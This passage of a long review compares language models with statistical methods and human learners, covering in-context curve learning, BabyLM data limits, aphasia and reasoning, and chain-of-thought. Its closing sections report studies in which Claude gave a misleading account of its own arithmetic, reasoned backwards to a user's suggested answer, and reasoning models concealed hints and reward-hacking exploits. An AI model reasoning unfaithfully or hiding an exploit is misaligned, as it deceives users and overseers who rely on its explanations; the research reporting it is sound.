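where σ_f² is the variance of the curves and σ_ε² that of the noise. The average size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the expected error is √(2/π) · √V(d), which then has to be averaged over all the distances that might occur. The paper's supplement has the root for a single distance, but the averaged formula has V(d) in its place. The next table shows what follows if both variances are 0.001, as the paper states.

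| Strategy | Average error |
|---|---|
| Know the curve exactly | 0.025 |
| Always answer 0 | 0.036 |
| Copy the nearest example, with the root | 0.036 to 0.050 |
| Copy the nearest example, as printed | 0.0016 to 0.0032 |

Under the printed formula, a copier would do about ten times better than someone who knew the curve. The models could not have beaten such a reference, but the paper reports that they did, so the mistake is probably only in the printed text. However, a later analysis in the paper sets the curves' variance to 1. If the curves had that scale, leaving out the root could have set the upper reference too high and made it easier to beat. Checking the code would show whether the root was also left out there.

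The table also shows a gap in the design. At the stated noise level, a program that always answered 0, the long-run average of the curves, would do at least as well as one that copied the nearest example, so a model could beat the upper reference without using the input. An error close to the regression's would show that the model uses the input, because the error from always answering 0 stays at 0.036 however many examples the prompt contains.

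### An apparent preference for jagged curves

Akata and colleagues also tested what kind of curve the models expect. For each answer, they calculated how probable it was under the predictions of Gaussian processes with different kernels, given the same examples. On curves with a single input, the answers were most probable under the jagged kernel and least probable under the smooth one, even when the smooth kernel had generated the curves. Llama and Gemma showed the same pattern. Since people seem to expect smooth curves, this looked like a real difference between models and people.

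However, the method favours jagged kernels whether a person or a model is guessing. A jagged curve can change a lot between two known points, so a jagged kernel predicts a wider range of values and penalises a miss less. Suppose, with invented figures, that both kernels predict 1, the smooth one with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the jagged one with 0.3. If a model answers 1.3, that answer has a probability density of 0.04 under the smooth kernel and 0.81 under the jagged one. A model that expected smooth curves but was slightly inaccurate would therefore look as if it expected jagged ones.

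Akata and colleagues discovered this themselves by running Gaussian process regressions with known kernels through the same analysis. The analysis also indicated a bias toward jagged curves in a regression that used the smooth kernel on smooth curves. To correct for this, they added the same extra variance, estimated from all the prediction errors, to every kernel's predictions. After the correction, smoother kernels described the models' answers better for some curves. Short length scales, which correspond to curves that change quickly, still fitted the answers best. With three or four inputs per example, the smooth kernel had fitted best even without the correction.

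The evidence that language models are biased towards jagged curves is therefore weak, although the paper still concludes that they consistently tend towards such curves and differ from people. Further training could also change the result, since after training on smooth curves, Qwen3's answers became more probable under smooth kernels and its errors fell towards the regression's. In a similar experiment, a Llama model's answers became more probable under every kernel, probably because they had become less noisy.

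A year earlier, three of the same researchers had likened language models more closely to humans. In *Large Language Models Are Good In-Context Function Learners*, Voudouris, Akata and Schulz (2025) gave small Llama models up to 199 examples and found that the models learned smoother curves more accurately, which the researchers called "a human-like behavioural motif". But smooth curves are easier for any competent method, including the regression, so "regression-like" would have been just as accurate a description. The two studies are consistent, since a learner can be more accurate on smooth curves and still expect jagged ones.

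### Estimating a distribution from a list of numbers

Liu, Sarfati and colleagues (2025), in *Density Estimation with LLMs*, started from a model's behaviour and looked for a statistical method to match it. They gave Meta's LLaMA-2 up to 200 two-digit numbers, drawn at random from a hidden distribution such as a bell curve. The prompt contained only the numbers and commas. The researchers used the model's probabilities for each possible next digit to calculate its probability for every number from 0 to 99. They treated these probabilities as the model's estimate of the hidden distribution and tracked how the estimate changed as the list grew.

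Statisticians often make such estimates by kernel smoothing, which puts a small bump on each observed number and averages the bumps:

p̂(x) = (1/nh) Σ K((x − Xᵢ)/h)

Here the Xᵢ are the n observed numbers, K is the shape of the bump and h is its width. The estimate is a row of spikes if the bumps are too narrow and a blur if they are too wide. The textbook rule makes the width proportional to n^(−1/5), so the width should halve when there are 32 times as many numbers.

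Liu and colleagues chose the bump's width and shape to best match LLaMA-2's estimate at each length of list. The shape depends on a number s, with the height of the bump proportional to exp(−|bx|ˢ), where b keeps the spread constant. The bump is a bell when s is 2 and has a sharper peak and longer tails when s is 1. The fitted smoother followed LLaMA-2 closely on bell-shaped, flat and irregular distributions. Estimates from Gemma and Mistral models, which other companies had trained, developed in much the same way.

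On a narrow bell curve, the width shrank much faster than the textbook rate of n^(−1/5). The bumps were also much more pointed than the usual bell, with s rising from about 0.1 to about 1, and they left more probability far from the observed numbers.

The paper describes this as a model with only two parameters, but Liu and colleagues refitted both at every length, which allows up to 400 values for a list of 200 numbers. To check whether this freedom would let the model imitate anything, they fitted it to another standard method, a histogram that starts with one imaginary observation in every bin, and the fit was poor. The close match with LLaMA-2 is therefore informative, although it was not exact. However, the model was fitted to estimates LLaMA-2 had already made, and predicting the next one would require fixing the widths and shapes in advance.

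The result also depends heavily on the statistical method chosen. In the main experiments, LLaMA-2 converged on narrow distributions much faster than textbook smoothing did, but the smoothing width used there ignored how spread out the numbers were. When Liu and colleagues used a common rule that accounts for spread, the textbook method matched or beat LLaMA-2 13B. They point out that the comparison is unfair to the model, which had to infer from a bare list of numbers that it should estimate a distribution.

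### Could a network be doing regression?

A model whose answers resemble smoothing may still be computing them in some other way. One reason to suspect a closer connection is attention, the operation by which a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, combines information from earlier tokens. Attention takes a weighted average. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, propose that a model given examples approximately computes

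ŷ = Σ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) / Σ K(x, xᵢ)

This is simpler than Gaussian process regression because it ignores noise and how similar the examples are to each other. For the two points above, it predicts 1.54 at x = 0.5.

Han and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, which judged whether film reviews were positive or negative after seeing some labelled ones. They took the attention weights from single attention heads, the units that carry out this averaging, and used them to average the labels. In the best cases, the result matched the model's own answer 89.2% of the time. GPT-J was right 89.6% of the time and the averages up to 86.4%, so the two would have agreed on about 79% of reviews even if their mistakes had been unrelated. The actual match is only about 10 percentage points higher, and picking the best heads after the fact inflates it.

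The weighted average explains why examples that resemble the question help most. It cannot explain why a language model's answers often change when the examples are reordered, since reordering does not change the average. Han and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their account does not explain why models perform so well when the example labels are random.

*Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that a transformer can carry out several standard methods on examples in its prompt. These include least squares (the ordinary line of best fit), ridge regression (which shrinks the slopes so that noise has less influence) and the Lasso (which sets many slopes to zero). A single transformer can also choose between methods by fitting them to some examples and checking them on the rest. *Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners* (Kim,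 Nakamaki and Suzuki) develops related theory for a much wider range of curves.

Bai and colleagues constructed suitable weights by hand for a transformer with a slightly simplified form of attention. In their experiments, transformers trained specifically on regression problems also came close to the best possible error at two different noise levels. Neither result shows that training on ordinary text produces such weights, and even specialised training may not. In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) trained small transformers to learn straight lines from examples. The networks failed on problems outside the range they had trained on, where linear regression would still have worked.

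### When nobody knows the best answer

Gaussian process regression sets a lower limit on error here only because Akata and colleagues generated the curves themselves and so knew the right kernel. Nobody knows the right kernel for house prices, for example. A language model might beat a regression on them because the statistician chose a bad kernel, or because the model had learned about houses from its training data. The regression would still be a useful comparison, but a model that came close to it might not be close to the best possible result.

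Many tasks don't have an agreed measure of error. Two editors can disagree about which of two summaries is better, and no one can calculate the smallest average error a summary could have. Akata and colleagues say it is unclear how far their results apply to ordinary uses, such as talking with a user or working on a new coding task.

### The same regression as a theory of people

Psychologists used Gaussian process regression to describe human learning years before anyone applied it to language models. They had long disagreed about how people learn that, say, pressing the accelerator further makes a car go faster. Some held that people work out a rule, such as a straight line, while others held that people go by similarity to what they have already seen. Griffiths, Lucas and colleagues showed in *Modeling human function learning with Gaussian processes* that these can be two descriptions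 of the same calculation. Any set of prior beliefs about which rules are likely corresponds to a kernel, which measures the similarity between inputs, and vice versa.

They compared the errors of seven versions of the regression with people's average errors in 13 learning tasks from earlier experiments. The correlations were all about 0.92 or 0.93, whether the regression allowed only straight lines, only smooth curves or a mixture. Since such different assumptions did equally well, the correlations are probably high mostly because some curves are harder for every learner. The sizes of the errors differed greatly between people and the regression. On one straight line, people were off by 0.20 on average and the mixed regression by 0.0001, partly because people also make slips when entering their answers.

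*A rational model of function learning*, by Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, later applied a fuller version of this approach to a wide range of experiments, and Schulz (2019) used Gaussian process regression to model how people generalise in 14 experiments. A close match with regression therefore cannot by itself show that a model learns differently from people. If the Qwen3 results meant that the model's learning was "only statistics", much the same would be true of the participants in these experiments.

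To tell people and models apart, researchers need cases where people depart from the regression. In *The Human Kernel*, Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015) looked for such cases by asking 40 people to continue a sawtooth and a staircase from a short stretch of each. Some participants continued the pattern sensibly. On the sawtooth, a Gaussian process with a flexible standard kernel soon fell back to its average, much as the regression on two points did at x = 4. Wilson and colleagues then inferred the kernels that would have produced people's answers, and suggested using the technique on other systems, such as neural networks.

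Wilson and colleagues also showed people five points and asked them to rank seven curves that might explain them. The curve that a standard statistical criterion favoured got 37% of the first-place votes. Most of the remaining votes went to simpler curves, and few went to more complicated ones. This supports the view that people lean towards smoothness, but the participants saw graphs, while Qwen3 had a list of numbers. Wilson and colleagues warn that people may show different biases when they see the data in another form. Akata and colleagues tested no people, so when they contrast Qwen3 with human expectations, they are comparing different tasks as well as different kinds of learner.

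Human expectations about curves can also appear in a language model's output. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) uses a language model to generate everyday learning problems. The relationships in these problems mostly slope upwards and pass close to zero. People tend to assume the same when they extrapolate. The model may have learned this expectation from human text, just as models may have learned the bias towards believable conclusions.

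## How much language a child and a model need

Qwen3 could learn a curve from a few dozen examples in a prompt, but only after Alibaba had trained it on about 36 trillion tokens. Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of that. Wilkins (2026) draws this contrast in the headline *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*. Some people go further and argue that an ability learned so differently from the way humans learn is not the real ability.

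### Counting the words

Nobody can record everything a child hears, so researchers record samples and extrapolate. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that children hear between 100,000 and 1 million words a month, depending on their surroundings. The next table compares this range with Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens. The highest figure for a 20-year-old includes years of reading two or three books a week.

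| Age | Words of experience | Qwen3's tokens for each of those words |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.6 to 36 million | 1 to 10 million |
| 5 | 6 to 60 million | 600,000 to 6 million |
| 20 | 30 to 400 million | 90,000 to 1.2 million |

In 2023 Frank estimated the gap between a child's language input and a model's at three to five powers of ten, using GPT-3 and Chinchilla. It has since widened to between five and seven. A token is usually a bit less than a word, but that hardly matters at this scale. The difference in what the two learn matters more. Qwen3 learned more than a hundred languages, along with programming and a good deal of law and medicine, while a five-year-old has learned one or two languages.

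A model trained on a narrower range of subjects is still trained on far more language than a child hears, though the ratio is smaller. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained models only on text that fits the American elementary school curriculum. They used 88 billion tokens, about 700 times the most a ten-year-old is likely to have heard, but they did not try to find the minimum needed.

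### Why children may need less

Frank suggests that evolution gives children a head start, either through innate expectations about objects and people or through a brain that learns certain things quickly. Children also see and touch what people talk about, and much of the speech they hear comes from someone responding to them. According to Technology Networks, Caroline Rowland and colleagues emphasise active engagement with the world. For example, a toddler can drop a spoon and hear what her father calls it.

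Counting only words may exaggerate the gap, because it ignores everything else a child takes in through the senses. Scientific American, reporting on a model that learned from one child's head-camera recordings, suggested that the right kind of data could narrow the gap dramatically. Researchers also test the two differently, giving models hard reasoning problems and children simple tasks with plenty of help. Frank thinks fairer tests would still leave a gap, since adults pass most of the models' tests after exposure to far less language.

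*Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026), an article in a Russian science magazine, describes a recent experiment in which models learned from sound alone. Uri Hasson's group at Princeton trained a separate model on the speech that each of eight children heard in their first thousand days. The models received the recordings day by day and reviewed each day's material in the evening, to imitate memory consolidation during sleep. They took about a simulated year to learn the sounds of English, then built up vocabularies of several thousand words at almost the children's pace. Models that got only some of the recordings learned far fewer words, and models without the evening review did poorly even with plenty of speech.

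That result seems to conflict with Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*. Frank used vocabulary checklists that parents had filled in for 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, if P is the probability that a child says a given word at age t, then

P / (1 − P) = C · t^κ

where C depends on the child and the word. If κ is 1, every month of listening adds the same amount to the odds. Frank's estimates for the five groups of children ran from 10.6 to 13.3. With κ at 10.6, a child who is 10% older has 2.7 times the odds of saying the word, instead of 1.1 times. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can pick up "ibex" from one trip to the zoo.

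When Frank trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, their κ stayed around 1. Children may speed up because their memory and processing improve, or because the words they know help them work out new ones. Frank acknowledges that parents' checklists also depend on how well a child can pronounce words. Some of the acceleration may therefore be in speaking.

Both studies can be right. Frank points out that many different mechanisms make vocabulary grow faster and faster, so Hasson's models could match the children's growth without learning the way children do. The models also had to learn sounds before words, which would delay their first words and make the later growth look steep. A model that has only heard speech may recognise "cup" as a recurring unit without connecting it to cups.

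### The BabyLM challenge

The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, limits the text a model may learn from to 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million in the Strict-Small track. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that children reach adult-like grammar at about five, after roughly 50 million words. A child's experience therefore falls between the two limits.

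*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. A model may read up to 1 billion words in the Strict track and 100 million in Strict-Small, counting repeats, which usually means ten passes through the text. The organisers introduced this cap in 2025 because extra passes had been raising scores and children do not learn language from hundreds of repetitions of the same text.

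Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, explain the scoring of the 2026 English tracks. Seven measures cover language tasks, such as choosing the grammatical sentence in a minimal pair or keeping track of an object that someone has moved. Two compare the model with people, by checking whether its word probabilities help explain human reading times and whether it learns words in the same order as children. If N is the average of the seven and H the average of the two, the overall score is

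(7N + 2H) / 9

On 8 September 2026, the highest Strict-Small score on the public leaderboard was 42.25, from N = 53.15 and H = 4.10. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a score of 37.38 for a plain GPT-2. These scores are hard to interpret on their own. H is low partly because the reading measure counts only what the model adds to simple predictors such as word length. Another entry had a higher N, 53.59, but an H of −3.72, so it was better at language tasks but less like people.

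The grammar test, BLiMP, is easier to read. It has 67,000 minimal pairs, and guessing gets half of them right.

| Learner | Text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 10 million words | 81% |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 100 million words | 86% |
| GPT-2 | 100 million words | 75% |
| Ten leading Strict-Small entries, September 2026 | 10 million words | 67% to 73% |
| Individual adults | | close to 90% |

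*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best Strict score in the 2026 round by early May was 80.75%. The cap on repeats is probably why the later scores are lower than GPT-BERT's. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no 2025 entry in the Strict track beat versions of GPT-BERT that the organisers had retrained under the new cap.

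Changes to the training task and the network have helped most. GPT-BERT learns partly by filling in hidden words, using the text on both sides. Children can hardly learn this way, because a listener can't use the rest of a sentence before hearing it. The 2025 winners on language tasks used new versions of this method, and one hid the words that were hardest for the model to predict. Qiushi Engine, an AI research system at Zhejiang University, produced the 2026 leader. It added compact restatements of the training text and hid more of the nearby clues, which pushed the model to use earlier context.

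Training models in ways that imitate childhood has helped much less. Teams have often put easy text before hard text, with no consistent benefit. Entries that also learned from pictures never beat the organisers' baselines, and none that learned from a teacher model's feedback beat those in the Strict track, so in 2026 the organisers merged both tracks into the main ones. This is weak evidence against sight and social contact as explanations of children's efficiency, because captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a child's everyday surroundings and few teams entered these tracks.

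Some entries also draw indirectly on far more text than the limits suggest. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026), in the 2026 multilingual track, beat its baseline by 11 points using text that a large language model had summarised and translated, as well as a bigger network and a vocabulary of single characters. The rules count the words the large model generates, but they count the words it was trained on only if the entrant copies its probabilities. This rule is defensible because a child with a well-read parent gets a similar advantage, but a high score achieved this way does not show that 100 million words were enough.

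### What a learning curve can tell a developer or a linguist

A statistician would ask how a learner's error falls as its data grow. For language models, a common formula is

L = E + B / D^β

Here L is the average prediction error, D is the amount of data, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. B and β describe the learner. Under this formula, 1% more data always removes about β% of the error above E. Frank's GPT-2 models behaved this way, but for the children the percentage removed grew.

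If β were 0.3 (an invented figure), ten times as much data would halve the avoidable error. A training method that halved B would do the same without extra text, so a developer could treat the method as equivalent to ten times as much data. That would help the developer decide whether to buy more text or hire more researchers, whereas knowing that a child would have needed less text would not.

GPT-BERT's errors on BLiMP fell from 19% to 14% when its training text grew tenfold. If they kept falling at that rate, they would reach 10%, about the level of an individual adult, at around 1.3 billion words. That is about 25 times what a five-year-old has heard, far less than the 600,000-fold data gap. This is a rough estimate, because two points cannot establish the shape of a curve and GPT-BERT read its text many times over. But it suggests that a large model uses most of its text to learn things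 other than basic grammar.

A linguist can plot performance against the amount of training text separately for each construction. Bazin and colleagues report that models did little better than chance at forming questions, and no better with 50 million words than with 10 million. On some related constructions, they got worse with more text. More of the same text is unlikely to fix this problem, which an average over all constructions would have hidden.

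### A slow learner and a look-up table

Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. There is a strong case for this, because enough practice can produce almost any single skill, so having one skill is little evidence of how well a learner will cope with something new. A learner that needed a million examples for one task may well need a million for the next. On this view, a model's exam results mostly reflect how much text it was trained on.

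The opposing view is that an ability is what a system can do now. Chen and colleagues took this view when they compared slow and fast learners of chess.

A woman might need 200 driving lessons when most people need 40. If she then drove safely for years, nobody would say that she can't really drive or doesn't understand what a red light means. Her slow learning doesn't count against the ability she learned, but it is a reason to expect that she will take a long time to learn to drive a lorry, which is the kind of thing Chollet wants to measure. His argument works for "intelligence" in the sense of learning new things, but not for "understanding" of something already learned.

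The problem with Maudlin's look-up table, which stores a reply for every conversation, is how it works now. It fetches each reply separately, and nothing it does for one question helps with another. Its history seems to matter because its answers stop being impressive once we know where they came from, but the table would be no more intelligent if it had appeared by accident. Fast learning wouldn't make it more intelligent either, since a computer could copy the whole table from another in a single pass.

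How a system learned is still useful evidence about how it works, since the trillions of words a model was trained on may already include the question it is asked.

The comparison also depends on when counting starts. GPT-6 Astra outperformed people on nearly all levels of the ARC-AGI-3 games, so it can learn a new game quickly after learning very slowly in training. If that training counts, human evolution arguably should too, and nobody knows how to convert evolution into a number of words.

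### Where the child is the right standard

Theories of language acquisition are about children, so the child has to be the standard for testing them. Chomsky argued that what children hear is compatible with infinitely many grammars, and that they could not settle on the right one without innate constraints specific to language. Language models have no such constraints built in, so a model that learned grammar from no more language than a child hears would seriously weaken his argument. A model trained on trillions of words can't confirm or refute it, because children hear far fewer.

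Some researchers have said that language models already refute Chomsky's argument. Bazin and colleagues reply that the BabyLM results don't support this, because the models fall short of people and do worst on the rare constructions the argument is about. They add that the results don't prove Chomsky right either. The models' failure is weaker evidence than a success would be, because another network without innate grammar might still succeed.

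They also found no consistent benefit from training on speech to children rather than on text such as Wikipedia, and take this as a sign that models and children learn differently. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because linguists disagree about how much such speech matters to children themselves, and Tsimane adults in Bolivia seldom speak directly to young children.

How much language a child needs doesn't show how reliable a model will be in use. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' letters needs to know its error rate on such letters. Knowing what the training text covered is more useful than knowing how much of it there was. Li and colleagues found that larger models, further training and examples in the prompt all improved performance on material from the elementary curriculum, but none of them helped much with more advanced material.

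## Thinking in words: people with aphasia and models that write out their steps

Many recent language models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The text often reads like someone thinking aloud, so readers can easily take it as a record of the model's thinking. Whether the comparison is a good one depends partly on how much people think in words, and psychologists disagree about that.

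### Arithmetic and logic after losing language

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, usually from a stroke. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested three men whose aphasia had destroyed most of their grammar. The men could not tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man", so they did no better than guessing when they had to match the sentence to one of two pictures. Subtraction also depends on order, since 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 have different answers. But on subtractions that tested this, the men scored 40, 35 and 37 out of 40.

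They also understood brackets. Someone who ignores the brackets in 36 ÷ (3 × 2) and works from left to right will get 24 instead of 6. Each man solved between 43 and 52 of 64 such problems, and only seven of their 52 combined mistakes came from ignoring the brackets in this way. One man, S.A., could match a spoken number above 20 to the right digits less than half the time, yet he got 19 of 20 written additions right, so he can hardly have been adding with spoken number words. All three men could use pencil and paper to write down intermediate results.

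Two decades later, Kean, Fung and colleagues tested S.A. again, along with G.S., another man with severe aphasia (*Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, 2026). The two men saw lists of numbers before and after a change, such as 5, 7 becoming 7, 5, 7, and had to work out the rule. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40. Neither differed significantly from people without aphasia. On puzzles with a missing pattern, both scored well above average for their age.

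Kean and colleagues also scanned the brains of healthy adults, looking at the language network, a set of areas mainly on the left side of the brain that respond when people understand or produce speech, writing or sign language. If people reason in sentences, this network should be more active when the reasoning gets harder. In one easy problem, the rule was that a block can't be yellow if it is large. The block was large, and people had to judge whether it followed that it wasn't yellow. A harder problem used the same rule, but the block was yellow, and people had to judge whether it followed that it wasn't large. The network responded strongly to both, as it would to any sentences, but no more strongly to the harder one. It was more active when people worked out a number rule than when they applied a known one, but the difference was less than a quarter of the difference between reading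 sentences and reading made-up words.

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews many studies showing that some people with severe aphasia can still plan, reason about causes and work out what someone else believes. It also reports that in healthy people, the language network is mostly inactive during mathematics, logic and the reading of computer code. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, have intellectual disabilities but close to typical language, so fluent language does not guarantee good reasoning.

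The language network is largely quiet during nonverbal tasks, but there is at least one exception. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (2021) found that the network responds when people judge events without words. Its two participants with aphasia, S.A. and P.R., had both taken part in the 2005 study. Scans show which areas are active during a task, and studies of brain damage show whether people can do the task without them, so the argument needs both.

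It also relies on very few patients. S.A.'s case alone is enough to refute the claim that nobody can reason without language. But it is weaker evidence about how most people reason, partly because he has had more than twenty years to find ways of working without language.

### What words add

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued in the 1930s that children first solve problems by talking with adults, then by talking aloud to themselves, and finally through silent inner speech. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) reviews later studies that fit this account. Children talk to themselves more when a task is hard, and those who talk to themselves more tend to solve more problems. This correlation doesn't show that the talking helps, because children who try harder might both talk more and succeed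 more often.

Baldo and colleagues' study is the best evidence here against Fedorenko and colleagues' view. They compared 37 stroke patients with aphasia to 23 without it. In one test, the patients arranged shuffled pictures into a story. In another, which needs less reasoning, they pointed out what was missing from a drawing.

| Test | With aphasia | Without aphasia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a picture story in order | 34.8% | 60.8% | 26.0 points |
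| Find what is missing from a drawing | 49.0% | 68.5% | 19.5 points |

After adjustments for age, education, time since the stroke and the size of the damaged area, only the first gap was statistically significant. Baldo and colleagues conclude that language helps with complex reasoning. But the damaged area was on average more than four times as large in the patients with aphasia, and no statistical adjustment can fully correct for such a difference. The two gaps are also fairly similar, and they don't necessarily differ just because only one is significant. Judged against healthy people of the same age, fewer of the patients with aphasia were clearly impaired on the picture stories (13.5%) than on the drawings (18.9%).

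Kean and colleagues respond to studies like this by noting that the language areas lie next to areas that support reasoning, and a stroke often damages both. That would explain why aphasia and poor reasoning often, but not always, occur together.

Growing up without language may affect reasoning more than losing it in adulthood. Baldo and colleagues describe a woman known as Chelsea, who was born deaf and had no access to language until she was 32. She did well on several visual tasks but poorly on those that needed reasoning. Fedorenko and colleagues agree that growing up without language is harmful, since children learn much of what they know from what others tell them. They add that some deaf children with almost no language still learn mathematics and reason about causes.

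The psychologist Gary Lupyan has tested whether words change how people perceive and sort things. In one experiment by Lupyan and colleagues, people learned which of two kinds of alien to approach and which to flee. Some also heard names for the two kinds. The names added no information, since everyone already knew there were two kinds, but people who heard them learned faster and made fewer mistakes. In *Mind Melds*, Suffill, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024) used shapes that anyone could tell apart. Students repeatedly saw a shape and then picked it out from a pair. Some heard a nonsense name with each shape, "talp" for one kind and "gek" for the other, while others heard white noise. Both groups picked the right shape 98% of the time.

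The students then arranged 20 shapes on a screen, putting similar ones close together. The researchers measured how sharply each student separated the two kinds:

C = log (average distance between shapes of different kinds / average distance between shapes of the same kind)

C was higher among the students who had heard the names, and their arrangements were also more alike. Both groups had the same visual practice, so the names must have caused these differences.

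Hearing a word may also affect what people see. In 2013 Lupyan and Emily Ward reported that people were better at detecting a picture hidden behind flickering patterns if they had just heard its name. Ostarek and Huettig (2017), in *Spoken words can make the invisible visible*, found a similar effect, and *The label-feedback effect is influenced by target category in visual search* (2024) found that hearing the name of a category helped people find an object more than white noise did. The explanation is in some doubt. According to *Semantic influences on object detection* (2025), some of the earlier studies paired each word with the same picture many times, so participants could have learned to respond to a curve or an edge that went with the word, without detecting the whole object.

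Lupyan and Daniel Mirman also found that people with aphasia had particular trouble picking out things that share a single feature, such as yellow things, compared with things that share many, such as animals. They suggested that silently repeating "yellow" helps people ignore everything else about a lemon or a canary. In *The language network is not engaged in object categorization*, Benn, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) did not find this pattern in 11 people with aphasia as a group, although three of five who had severe trouble naming things did show it. In healthy people, the language network responded little to either kind of category, while brain areas involved in many demanding tasks were active. Benn and colleagues suggest that damage to those areas causes the trouble with picking things out by a single feature.

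The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Both can accept that adults are able to do many kinds of reasoning without words, and that words and other symbols are useful tools for it. Kean and colleagues accept that words can help people learn abstract ideas, and that writing or saying an intermediate result saves having to keep it in mind. But they add that digits and diagrams also serve these purposes, and that nobody yet knows whether words work better. Lupyan's experiments show that labels help, but not that people need them to sort or reason. The linguist Jeffrey Watumull would not be satisfied with this middle ground. In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, he replies to Fedorenko and colleagues that language creates thoughts, mainly for communicating with oneself. But he argues from linguistic theory and aesthetics, which give no reason to doubt S.A.'s scores.

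The evidence from people with aphasia doesn't settle whether a machine trained on language can reason. In the human brain, language and logic depend largely on different areas, and damage can remove one and leave the other. A language model learns from text that includes proofs and worked sums as well as conversation. Researchers can find out whether this training produced reasoning along with grammar only by studying the model.

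### Why writing helps a model

A language model calculates each token by passing its input through a fixed stack of layers, each of which builds on the results of the layer below. A model that has to answer at once gets one pass through the stack. If it writes some text first, it gets another pass for every token, and each pass can start from what the earlier ones wrote. For a model with L layers that writes T tokens before its answer, the longest possible chain of operations is about

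L × (T + 1)

layers long. With 80 layers (an invented figure), a model that answers at once can do at most 80 steps in a row. If it writes 500 tokens first, it can do about 40,000.

This matters when each step needs the result of the one before. Suppose each line of a 1,000-line program changes the number left by the previous line. A model with 80 layers may be unable to work out the final number in a single pass, but it can write down the number after each line. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that a model cannot solve many problems of this kind in a single pass, and that writing out steps extends what it can compute. They compare the model to a student who fails to solve a problem in their head but succeeds with pen and paper.

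A model's steps don't have to be in words. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the activity in the model's final layer consists of thousands of numbers. The model built by Hao and colleagues feeds this activity back in as the next input without converting it to a word. Ibrahim and Cheng cite this work as a challenge to the assumption that models must reason in human language. The men with aphasia in the 2005 study also used something other than words for their intermediate results, which they noted in digits.

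Words have the advantage that a model's training text is full of them. Ibrahim and Cheng report the view that asking for step-by-step reasoning improves a model's answers by steering it towards the kind of text in which people explain their solutions. On that view, chain of thought works because it suits the training data, and its resemblance to human thinking is a side effect. This is compatible with the extra computation also helping, because additional passes are of little use unless the model has learned what to write in them.

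A model can also use information it never writes down. When it produces a new token, each layer can use what the layer below produced for all the earlier tokens. Only the final layer's results have to become text before they can go through all the layers again. So the text can be necessary for reaching an answer and still leave out much of what led to it.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in 2025 by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers short questions. The researchers replaced parts of the model with an approximation that is easier to interpret and traced how its internal features influenced one another. They then checked the results by altering some of those features in the original model.

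When Claude added 36 and 59, it used two main paths at the same time. One path estimated the answer at roughly 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which must be 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. Combining the two gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the one and added the tens.

Claude described the method schools teach for addition, but the tracing found that it had used a different one. Claude had learned to add and to explain addition from different evidence. Training rewarded it for predicting the right digits by any method, while the explanations in its training text describe how people add. A program trained to continue text can therefore be expected to give the school method as its explanation.

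Claude gave the answer first and the explanation afterwards, so the explanation could not have helped to produce the answer. The example therefore doesn't test chain of thought, although it is often used against it. If Claude had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" before answering, it could have used those words to work out the tens. Lindsey and colleagues also said that their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they had tried.

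In a case from the same paper, the misleading text came before the answer. The researchers asked Claude to multiply the cosine of a large number by five and round down, and mentioned that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote what looked like an ordinary calculation, saying that the cosine was about 0.8 and that five times 0.8 is 4. The tracing showed that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because it would lead to the suggested answer.

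### Hints that go unmentioned

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often this happens in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. Some hints were a user's opinion, and others were more suspicious, such as an answer in the file's hidden data. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. They then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

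On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left it out were longer on average than the ones that mentioned it, and often contained elaborate arguments for the answer.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks that rewarded picking a planted wrong answer. The models learned to do this almost every time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned the exploit in less than 2% of cases.

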